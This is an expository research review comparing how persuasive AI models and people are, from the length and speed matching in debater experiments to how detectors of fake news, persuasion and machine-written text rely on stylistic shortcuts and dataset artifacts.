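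On average, models and people were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of AI (Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, and an estimated 76% of the variation reflected real differences between studies (the I² statistic). Claude's 7.6-point lead in the quiz corresponds to about 0.38 standard deviations of quiz takers' compliance rates, far above the 0.02 average.

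Hölbling and colleagues tested three moderators, or study features that might explain why results differ: the AI model, the topic area, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. None had a significant effect on its own. A statistical model with all three explained 82% of the variation between studies, but it estimates six coefficients from 12 results, and they warn that it may fit the quirks of these studies.

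They recorded text length in three categories (under 200 words, 200 to 500 words, and dialogue with several rounds) but left it out of the moderator analyses. The categories would have been little use there anyway. "Dialogue" covers the same five estimates as their category for conversations, and both estimates in the 200-to-500-word group come from one study of health stories. The categories also describe how long the texts were in general, not how much more the AI wrote than the person.

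Hölbling and colleagues present their strict selection of studies as a way to isolate the models' own persuasive effect. They required a direct comparison between AI and human content, but not similar lengths or similar human writers. To test whether length explains the disagreement, they would need the ratio of AI to human words in each study, which was about five in the quiz. They could then check whether the AI's advantage rises with that ratio, although seven studies would reveal only a very strong relationship.

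## Persuasion tested against expert debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz had no training or time to prepare, so Claude's lead over them may not extend to people who argue for a living. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

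Three of the experiments measured changes of opinion. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then connected them at random to a person or an AI model arguing for that position, or to GPT-4o for a chat about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The text conversations ran for two to ten turns and typically took 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is how much higher the final ratings were among participants whose partner argued for the position than among those who had the unrelated chat, after adjusting for initial views.

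Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as persuaders. In these three experiments, they were prompted to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

### Five groups of human persuaders

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
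| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid research and coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners came from the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public, who had competed at the same task for three weeks. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. Every group except the random members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000.

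The AI models beat all five groups. Their lead held on each of the ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best person reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI models. The estimation method pulls individual results toward the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI models' result, but chance alone would produce about 16.

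The coached debaters were members of the original group who returned for the second experiment. A practice tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which is not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

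The table may understate the benefit of coaching, because the AI's 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters comes from an analysis that pools three experiments. In their own experiment, debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards.

### Matching length and speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI models produced 294 words in less than a second. The experiment's rules contributed to this gap. Persuaders couldn't type while waiting for an answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. A debater with eight hours of research therefore had to retype every fact in each conversation.

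The second experiment included a constrained AI to find out how much of the lead depended on this difference in output. Its targets were 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, based on the uncoached debaters in the first experiment. To control speed, the software delayed each reply by a time drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the extremes cut off.

Length was harder to control. Hackenburg and colleagues put the target in the prompt, but some models regularly wrote more than requested and others less. Cutting off each reply at the 51st word would have left unfinished sentences. The researchers instead changed the target every day to make up for earlier errors:

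new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned data already collected. The model's final average will be pM, from the data already collected, plus (1 − p) times the new target, from the remaining data. Setting this sum equal to E and solving for the target gives the formula.

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data. Its new target for the remaining 60% is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If its remaining replies average 45 words, its final average will be 51. If it instead averages 50 words per reply over the next 20% of the data, its running average falls to 56.7 and the next target becomes 42.5.

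This method works only if the corrections start early. A model that still averaged 60 words after 90% of the data would need a target of −30 words for the remaining 10%. The method also matches only the average, so a model could meet the target by alternating between 20-word and 80-word replies. In the example, early participants would have read noticeably longer replies than later ones. This difference matters little if each extra word has about the same effect across this range, but it could bias the result if the first few dozen words matter most.

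The length match with the coached debaters was also looser than the formula implies. After coaching, the debaters wrote about 61 words per reply, about 20% more than the AI's target of 51. The method didn't equalize the number of replies, so the total text per conversation could still differ.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The interval rules out a lead even half as large as the original. Because the models actually wrote short messages here, this is much better evidence than the mediation analysis of the quiz, which had to estimate the effect of such messages without having any.

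### Whether the number of facts explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI models won because writing quickly and at length let them fit more facts into a conversation. This idea came from a much larger study published in 2025, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying information.

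The information strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, but it made some models' claims less accurate. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among models tuned by AI companies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues concluded that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly.

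The later experiments with experts supported this explanation. Restricting the AI's length and speed cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation did. But people who have changed their minds may rate the arguments more highly, so these ratings could partly be a result of persuasion.

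Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasion. Across conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Because this figure is based on a small set of averages, it is weak evidence of how well the number of claims predicts whether a particular person will change their mind.

Finally, the researchers adjusted the comparison between AI and people for the logarithm of the number of claims, which treats an increase from 5 to 10 claims as equal to one from 20 to 40. At the same number of claims, people were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI when the constrained AI was left out (−3.0 to 1.1) and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is significant, so the number of claims could account for most of the AI's original lead.

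The first of these estimates is limited by how little the debaters' and the AI's claim counts overlap. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The unconstrained AI made 37. A comparison at equal numbers of claims therefore depends almost entirely on whether the logarithmic curve is right.

The constrained AI comes closer to the human range, but its result is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. It made about 12 claims per conversation, more than two and a half times as many as the coached debaters, yet it was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen more relevant facts or responded better to what the other person said. The AI's long delays may also have reduced the benefit of its extra claims.

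A result from the 2025 study also suggests that other qualities matter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a program to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the gain, so the program must have selected mostly for something else.

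Neither study randomly assigned the number of claims, so people who are easier to persuade may simply draw out more claims, as with word count in the quiz. The researchers in the 2025 study did randomize the instruction to use information, but such an instruction can change a model's tone and argument structure as well as the number of facts it gives.

### An experiment that varied length and facts separately

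*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to separating length from content. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it in three messages. With its standard instructions, the model wrote 1,226 words per conversation and lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale.

In another randomly assigned group, the researchers told GPT-4 to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words and made about a third fewer claims, but belief fell by 13.8 points. The short version's advantage was 2.7 points after adjustment for people's initial beliefs, with a plausible range from −1.5 to 6.9. In a third group, the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

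The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so it could have missed a modest loss from brevity. Still, the range for the short version makes a loss of more than 1.5 points unlikely. The instruction to avoid facts had a much clearer effect, but it also led the model to use more stories and emotional appeals.

When GPT-4 had to be brief, it mostly kept the evidence and dropped friendly remarks and attempts to find common ground. This may be one reason shortening its replies made them so little less persuasive. Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than how much of it is given.

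This seems to conflict with the result for the constrained AI, which lost 4.2 points compared with the unconstrained version. But the "short" replies to conspiracy believers still averaged about 196 words, nearly four times the constrained AI's target. Extra length may help a lot up to one or two hundred words and very little after that. The topics may also matter, because one well-chosen fact can undermine the evidence for a conspiracy theory, while an opinion on immigration or pensions usually rests on several considerations.

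### Length and speed changed together

The constrained AI was both briefer and slower, so the experiment can't show how much of the 4.2-point loss came from each change. Waiting a minute and a half for every reply could reduce persuasion even if the words stayed the same. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that people using an ordinary chatbot were 2.2 percentage points less likely to send another message after a reply in the slowest tenth than after one in the fastest tenth. On average they sent another message 39% of the time. Paid participants are probably more patient, but slow replies may still make them less attentive.

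A delay can also help. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes earlier studies in which chatbots that waited before answering seemed more human-like, and others in which variable response times made people more willing to follow a chatbot's advice. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the constrained AI's human-likeness ratings rose by 7.5 points. The delay may therefore have had opposing effects, and the net effect could be in either direction.

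Two more groups would separate the effects of length and speed. One would receive 51-word replies immediately, and the other would receive 294-word replies after 92 seconds. If the short, immediate replies were nearly as persuasive as the unconstrained AI's, the delay would explain most of the constrained AI's loss of persuasiveness. If they were only as persuasive as the constrained AI's, length would be the better explanation.

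### The lead in practice and the lead at equal output

The second experiment gives three of the four figures needed for a full comparison of source and output. These figures are effects in points, calculated from the coached debaters' result and the AI's leads over them.

| Source | About 50–60 words per reply, with a delay | About 294 words per reply, immediately |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 9.7 | 13.8 |
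| Coached debaters | 9.7 | not tested |

The 4.1-point difference between the AI's usual performance and the debaters' is the total effect of the source. This is the relevant figure for a regulator concerned about campaigns that use chatbots to talk to voters.

The zero difference under equal constraints suggests that these models had no special skill in wording or psychological insight that let them beat champion debaters with 50 words at a time. A platform could also use the AI's two figures to estimate the effect of limiting the length and speed of chatbot replies. Such a limit would reduce the AI's persuasive effect by about 30%, from 13.8 to 9.7 points, but leave it as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

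When the AI was held to the length and speed of champion debaters, it only equaled them, but they were much more persuasive than ordinary people. Random members of the public had an effect of 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. This suggests that a brief, slow AI would still persuade more effectively than most people. The comparison is only approximate, because these groups took part in other experiments and the AI was not matched to their length and speed.

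As with the quiz, the AI's lead might be smaller against people who can paste in prepared messages, or against a team that researches and writes each reply together. The 4.1-point figure may also not apply to conversations between friends or between doctors and patients, because none of the persuaders knew the people they addressed.

A paid conversation also differs greatly from a real campaign. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the models' success in experiments has not led to visible real-world persuasion, although campaigns and intelligence agencies can use them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly warns that real influence may be harder to achieve. Someone who would talk to a chatbot about pensions for 14 minutes when paid may ignore its first message on social media. This affects the size of the risk more than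 whether AI or people persuade better, since human canvassers also have to get people's attention.

### Donations and later opinions

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for this charity between 2016 and 2023.

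Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. Claude's lead of 10.8 pence was clear (6.4 to 15.1 pence). The claim that Claude was nearly three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 12.8 pence.

This experiment didn't test an AI limited to short, slow replies, so it's unclear whether Claude would have kept its lead under those limits. The explanation based on facts may not apply in the same way either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with changes in their attitudes (0.85) but not in their behavior (−0.16). Telling people more about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to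 get them to act.

Hackenburg and colleagues took this into account and told Claude to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on that technique and on six others it hadn't been told to use, such as helping people plan their donation. Longer messages might have made room for all these techniques. But when one persuader scores higher on everything, the ratings may also reflect participants' favorable overall impression of that persuader.

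In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again, typically 10 months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about 5 months after those in the last two. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

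### A model in formal debates

In the opinion experiments, only the participant argued against the persuader. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides formally argue for and against a motion. Five people who didn't know the debaters' identities judged each six-turn debate.

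The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th out of 21 on average score. Raters generally scored it higher than the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most aspects of substance, such as evidence and originality.

This result is close to 50%, but it is also consistent with a moderate difference in either direction. The win rate appears to be a share of the 500 individual judgments, and judgments of the same debate are not independent. If the five raters usually agreed with one another, the model's true win rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%.

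The near-tie resembles the result for the constrained AI, but how strongly it supports that result depends on the length of the speeches. If both sides wrote about the same amount, the debates are a second case of a model roughly matching skilled people at equal length. If the model wrote much more, the extra words helped it little with these raters. An opponent can challenge weak claims as soon as the model makes them, which may reduce the benefit of making many claims. Llama 3.1 is also older than most of the models that faced the champions, so newer models might do better under the same rules.

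## False news written by people and by models

Platforms and readers can limit the harm from false news if they recognize it. If false text were harder to catch when a model wrote it, models would be useful for propaganda even if they argued no better than people. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) found that automatic detectors labelled most of ChatGPT's true articles false. The detectors also caught nearly all of ChatGPT's false articles, while missing many written by people, but much of that success came from their general bias against ChatGPT's text.

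### Crossing source with truth

To find a bias like this, researchers need true and false articles by both people and a model, which is called a crossed design. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that earlier work on machine-generated fake news treated all model text as false. That work therefore had no true articles by models, although news agencies already used models to draft and edit legitimate stories.

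In an invented example, a detector ignores what an article says and labels it false whenever a model wrote it. A researcher tests it on 1,000 articles.

| Kind of article | Number | Labelled false | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| False, by a person | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| True, by a model | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| False, by a model | 470 | 470 | 470 |

The detector is right about 950 of the 1,000 articles, or 95%, because nearly all the model text is false and nearly all the human text is true. With 250 true and 250 false articles from each source, it would be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

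The crossed design also shows whether a detector uses anything besides the source. A detector that uses only the source is equally likely to label a model's article false whether the article is true or false. If it correctly labels 99% of the false model articles, it will correctly label only 1% of the true ones. A higher figure for the true ones means that the detector also uses other information.

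### What the trained detectors had learned

Su and colleagues used news articles about celebrities and politics that fact-checkers had labelled true or false. They gave ChatGPT the title and description of each false article and had it write a new false article, which produced 4,084 articles about celebrities and 97 about politics. They then trained ten detectors, based on small language models such as RoBERTa and BERT, on true and false articles by people but only false ones by ChatGPT.

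To fill the missing cell, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. They tested the detectors on these paraphrases, then retrained them with such paraphrases added to the training data. The table shows the share of gossip articles that the detectors classified correctly.

| Kind of article | RoBERTa-large | Range over ten detectors | RoBERTa-large, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by people | 80.9% | 80.2% to 93.0% | not reported |
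| False, by people | 78.0% | 56.4% to 78.0% | 84.5% |
| True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24.2% | 24.2% to 58.0% | 90.7% |
| False, by ChatGPT | 99.9% | 97.9% to 99.9% | not reported |

Before retraining, RoBERTa-large labelled 76% of ChatGPT's true articles false, compared with 19% of the true articles by people. It used some information besides whether a person or ChatGPT had written the article, because a detector using only that would have labelled 0.1% of the true paraphrases correctly, not 24%. But it was worse at separating true from false articles when ChatGPT had written them. The share it labelled false was 59 percentage points higher for false articles than for true ones among those by people, but only 24 points higher among those by ChatGPT.

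The true paraphrases don't seem to have been obviously worse than the originals. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs from each collection and gave both versions nearly the same scores for readability and credibility. But ChatGPT's false articles differed from the human ones in many surface features, including length, word length and punctuation.

Su and colleagues also used a simpler detector, a logistic regression, and removed the features that differed between human and ChatGPT falsehoods. Its accuracy on false articles by people rose from 47% to 54%, but its accuracy on true articles by people fell from 77% to 72%, and overall accuracy fell as well. Some of the removed features had apparently helped to separate true articles from false ones.

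Adding true ChatGPT text to the training data worked much better. ChatGPT's style then appeared in both true and false articles, so it no longer indicated that an article was false. On gossip, all ten detectors improved on both true paraphrases and human-written false articles.

Su, Cardie and Nakov then varied the mix of training data for RoBERTa-large. In one condition, people had written all the false training articles, while half the true ones were by people and half by ChatGPT. The detector then caught 80% of false articles by people but only 20% of those by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT had written all the false training articles, the detector caught only 26% of false articles by people.

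The detection rate changed most when ChatGPT had written all the true training articles. The detector caught 4% of ChatGPT's false articles when people had written all the false training articles, and 98% when ChatGPT had written a third of them. Because the detection rate depends so heavily on the training data, it is a poor measure of how deceptive a model's false text is.

Detectors trained only on human articles did fairly well on all four kinds. Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend this approach when the share of incoming news written by models is unknown. Even these detectors generally caught ChatGPT's false stories more often than people's, so the training mixture doesn't explain the whole difference. ChatGPT's false stories may have been more formulaic.

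### The same false story in a model's words

When ChatGPT writes a new false article, its claims may be easier or harder to believe than those in the human-written article. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) tried to keep the false message the same and change only how it was written. Their three methods differ in how much they hold fixed.

| Method | What the model receives | Instruction | What may change |
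|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The whole false article | Keep the content the same | Wording |
| Rewriting | The whole false article | Keep the content, but make it more convincing, in a serious, calm and informative style | Wording and tone |
| Open-ended generation | A few opening sentences that sum up the article | Write a piece of news | Wording, tone, details and length |

Ten people recruited online read false political news and labelled each item "factual" or "nonfactual" from the text alone. They judged 100 items written by people and 50 that ChatGPT produced with each method. Chen and Shu also gave GPT-4 the full set of 270 false political items, along with 231 about celebrities and 86 about Covid-19, and their ChatGPT versions. GPT-4 had no special training for this task. The table shows the share of false items that each judge caught.

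| Judge and subject | By people | Paraphrased | Rewritten | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, politics | 40.7% | 38.4% | 24.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4, politics | 48.6% | 41.7% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4, celebrities | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4, Covid-19 | 52.7% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 27.5% |

The ten human judges did almost as well on paraphrases as on the human articles, and four did better. ChatGPT's ordinary wording therefore made no clear difference to their performance. Nine did worse on rewritten items, and all ten did worse on open-ended ones.

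The detection rate fell for rewritten items both because the source changed and because the model was told to make the articles calmer and more convincing, an instruction the original writers never received. A human editor given the same instruction might have lowered the rate just as much. The full 16.5-point difference is still the relevant figure for a platform worried about misuse, because a propagandist can easily add that instruction to a prompt.

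The rewritten and open-ended versions may also have contained new claims. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the same three prompts to a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and found that paraphrases stayed closest to the original, rewriting sometimes added invented details, and open-ended generation added many. The drop for open-ended items could therefore come from more believable details as well as from style.

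Content can greatly affect how often people detect false news. When Chen and Shu simply asked ChatGPT to write a piece of news, it invented dates, names and quotations, and human judges caught only 9.6% of the resulting pieces. There were no human articles making the same claims to compare them with, so this low figure doesn't show that ChatGPT's style was more deceptive than that of human writers.

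### Why the two results differ

The trained detectors were trained on thousands of correctly labeled falsehoods by ChatGPT, while Chen and Shu's human judges and GPT-4 had no such training. The results differ most clearly for celebrity news, which both studies took from the same collection. The trained detectors caught at least 98% of ChatGPT's false stories. GPT-4 caught about 5% and did no better on false stories written by people.

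The studies also held different things constant in their false stories. For the trained detectors, ChatGPT wrote new articles from a title and description, which is closer to open-ended generation than to paraphrasing. Both findings can be true, since a detector can use a model's style to recognize its falsehoods while untrained readers find a calm, informative style more credible.

Chen and Shu left out true news because they wanted to compare how hard different falsehoods were to catch, so we can't tell whether their judges became worse at separating true from false or just more trusting. Suppose the judges would have labelled as false 30% of true articles written by people, but only 14% of true articles rewritten by ChatGPT. They would then have labelled false articles as false 10.7 percentage points more often than true ones for human text, and 10.2 points more often for rewritten text.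 Their ability to tell the two apart would be almost unchanged, even though they let more false stories through.

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which included true model-written items, gives a more favorable picture of readers. People correctly judged 75.1% of the false model-written items and 65.8% of the true ones, so they called false items false about 41 percentage points more often than they called true items false. The study used different texts and readers from Chen and Shu's, so its results don't show how Chen and Shu's judges would have rated true articles.

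In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had readers rate news on two scales, one from fake to legitimate and the other from machine to human. Separate scales let a reader say that an item is probably true and probably written by a model, which a single choice between "real" and "fake" doesn't allow. The researchers mainly wanted to compare models with one another, so about 98% of their items were written by models. The study is therefore more useful for its rating method than for comparing human and model news.

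### Stylistic shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on whether a text is true. Wan and colleagues tested how strongly detectors rely on shortcuts. They used Llama 3 to rewrite true and false texts in contrasting styles, such as formal and informal. They trained detectors on, for example, formal falsehoods and informal truths, then tested them on informal falsehoods and formal truths. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets.

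| Detector | Ordinary test | Rewriting methods reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 17.3% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3, no training for the task | 58.8% | 54.8% | 56.4% | 56.9% |
| Mistral, no training for the task | 53.9% | 52.6% | 54.3% | 54.3% |

The trained detectors did far worse than guessing because they kept relying on stylistic cues that now matched the wrong label. For the column on rewriting methods, Wan and colleagues used different methods from Chen and Shu's list for the true texts and the false ones. Even the difference between a paraphrase and an open-ended article could mislead a detector.

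This is a worst case, because style matched truth perfectly in the training data. Accuracy rose steeply when Wan and colleagues added training examples that broke the pattern. Weaker patterns may still reduce accuracy on existing datasets. In a collection of Twitter rumors, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 90% to 31% when the link between emotional tone and truth was reversed between training and testing, although this test had only 29 items.

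The accuracy of Llama 3 and Mistral hardly changed when the styles switched, but it was only a little above 50% to begin with. If a detector has learned little about either truth or style, switching the styles can't lower its accuracy much.

Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 rewrite all the texts before training and testing, much as Si and colleagues normalized research proposals for human reviewers. Reducing each text to a factual summary raised BERT's accuracy from 17% to 44% when the rewriting methods were reversed. Paraphrasing raised it from 7% to 63% when word choice was reversed. Neither method restored the original 78%. When there were few stylistic cues for the detector to use, the rewriting lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

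### Catching persuasion instead of falsehood

A text can manipulate readers without making false claims. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize persuasive techniques in human and model text. Its benchmark, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts in six languages and draws on news articles, diplomats' social media posts and arguments from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

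Four models produced new versions of persuasive human texts by paraphrasing them, making their persuasion subtler or stronger, or writing a new persuasive text from a short factual summary. The same four models then served as detectors, without training for the task. The rows below show F1 scores for English news, except the last, which shows the average change from human text across all the English data.

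| | By people | Paraphrased | More subtle | Stronger | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words, whole benchmark | 72 | 79 | 81 | 87 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Average change | – | −0.7% | −20.4% | +5.3% | +9.8% |

The pattern was similar in all six languages. Length can't easily explain it, because the subtle versions were only slightly longer than the paraphrases and the open-ended ones were the shortest. The instruction mattered, while paraphrasing alone made little difference, as with Chen and Shu's human judges.

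Open-ended texts were the easiest to detect here but the hardest in Chen and Shu's political news. Much of this difference comes from the prompts. Chen and Shu asked for a piece of news, while Modzelewski and colleagues told the models that the text "must contain persuasion", which led to more commands and other obvious signs of persuasion.

The subtle versions are more worrying, though persuasion that a detector misses may also work on fewer readers. Human checkers found that nearly 98% of a sample of model texts met the criteria for persuasion, but Modzelewski and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the texts changed readers' minds.

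The benchmark also lacks one cell of the crossed design, non-persuasive texts written by models, because the models rewrote only the persuasive texts. A detector that rated model text as more persuasive in general would have scored well on the stronger and open-ended versions, just as the invented detector scored well on false news. Adding non-persuasive texts by models would reveal such a bias.

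Some of the scores also reflect very little skill. Half the texts in most of these tests were persuasive, so a detector that called every text persuasive would have an F1 score of 0.67. On the Reddit arguments written by people, the four detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67.

### Celebrity news in a sober style

If detectors treat a style as a sign of fake news, they may also wrongly flag people who write in it. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested this with true articles from the celebrity collection used by Su and colleagues and by Chen and Shu. Lai asked four recent models to label each article real or fake, and compared the results for gossip with those for "hard" news, such as reports on court cases.

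| Model | True gossip labelled fake | True hard news labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

To test whether style caused the difference, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 true gossip articles as hard news. DeepSeek labelled five articles fake before the rewrite and five after, correcting three errors and making three new ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 11 fake before and 16 after. Lai concludes that style alone probably doesn't explain why the models label true gossip as fake.

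This conclusion is plausible, but the rewriting also shortened the articles from an average of 231 words to 139 and removed about half of the names of people, places and organizations. A sober tone may have made the articles more believable while the loss of detail made them less so. Double rewriting, which Reber and colleagues used to cancel a rewriter's side effects, would give a cleaner comparison if the rewriter also kept the facts and length the same.

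Random variation is another problem in such a small test. When Lai repeated the same request for 249 gossip articles that DeepSeek had wrongly labelled fake, DeepSeek changed its answer for 94 of them. A few answers among 50 rewritten articles could therefore change even if style had no effect. GPT-5.2's increase from 11 to 16 is also small enough to be chance.

The instructions again made a difference, at least for one model. When Lai told DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, it corrected 77 of the 155 errors that remained after the repeat. It caught about as many false stories as before (54%, compared with 51%).

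Claude and Gemini rarely labelled true gossip false, but Lai didn't report how many false stories they detected. GPT-4 also labelled little gossip false in Chen and Shu's study, and it missed 96% of the false stories written by people. The newer models may be much better at recognizing false gossip, or they may label most gossip real. Lai would need to test them on false stories as well to tell which is true.

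## Recognizing that a machine wrote a text

Style is the main evidence that a text was written by AI, and a detector would have little to go on without it. This differs from detecting false news, where a program that relies on a model's writing style as a shortcut can make mistakes. Style misleads an AI-writing detector only when it reflects how researchers collected the test texts instead of who wrote them. If the human texts are casual forum posts and the model's are formal essays, a detector can score well by telling posts from essays.

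Giving people and models the same task doesn't remove every easy clue to who wrote a text. In *Who Thinks First?*, the model's essays averaged 496 words and people's averaged 277 under the same instructions. If the lengths in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a rule that attributes every essay over 420 words to the model would be right about 95% of the time. This difference isn't a flaw in the data, but the rule would be of little use to a teacher, because a student can ask the model for a 280-word essay.

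### Clues from the way a test was built

SemEval-2024, a competition for detectors, included abstracts of scientific papers. The human abstracts kept the spacing and line breaks of their source files, with lines of about 76 characters, while lines in the models' abstracts were typically about 480. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) found that every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine-written ones. Checking for a double space therefore gives the right answer 99% of the time.

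They also trained a simple classifier on 27 features, such as sentence length and punctuation, that don't depend on which words a text contains. It had an F1 score of 0.997 on these abstracts, but only 0.73 once all of them had the same formatting.

Such a clue can also distort a ranking of detectors. RoBERTa scored 0.997 and DeBERTa 0.71 when trained on the same abstracts, probably because DeBERTa discards line breaks when it splits a text into tokens. RoBERTa lost this advantage on four other collections without the clue, where it gave every text the same label and scored 0.33. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardized the formatting before training, RoBERTa's average score on those collections rose to 0.68.

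Detectors trained on other data can rely on formatting too. Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style of machine-written abstracts to match the human ones, without changing any words. As a control, they made similar edits that kept the machine pattern. Compared with the control, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions. Before the edits, that detector had identified fewer than half of the machine-written abstracts.

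Other collections contain more obvious clues. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, examined DetectRL, a popular test collection. Almost 95% of its texts by Claude began with a phrase such as "Here is", which anyone passing the text off as their own would delete. Detectors trained on these texts came to rely on such phrases, so adding one to a human text could make a detector flag it as AI. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GPT-4o used double line breaks in almost every text in another collection.

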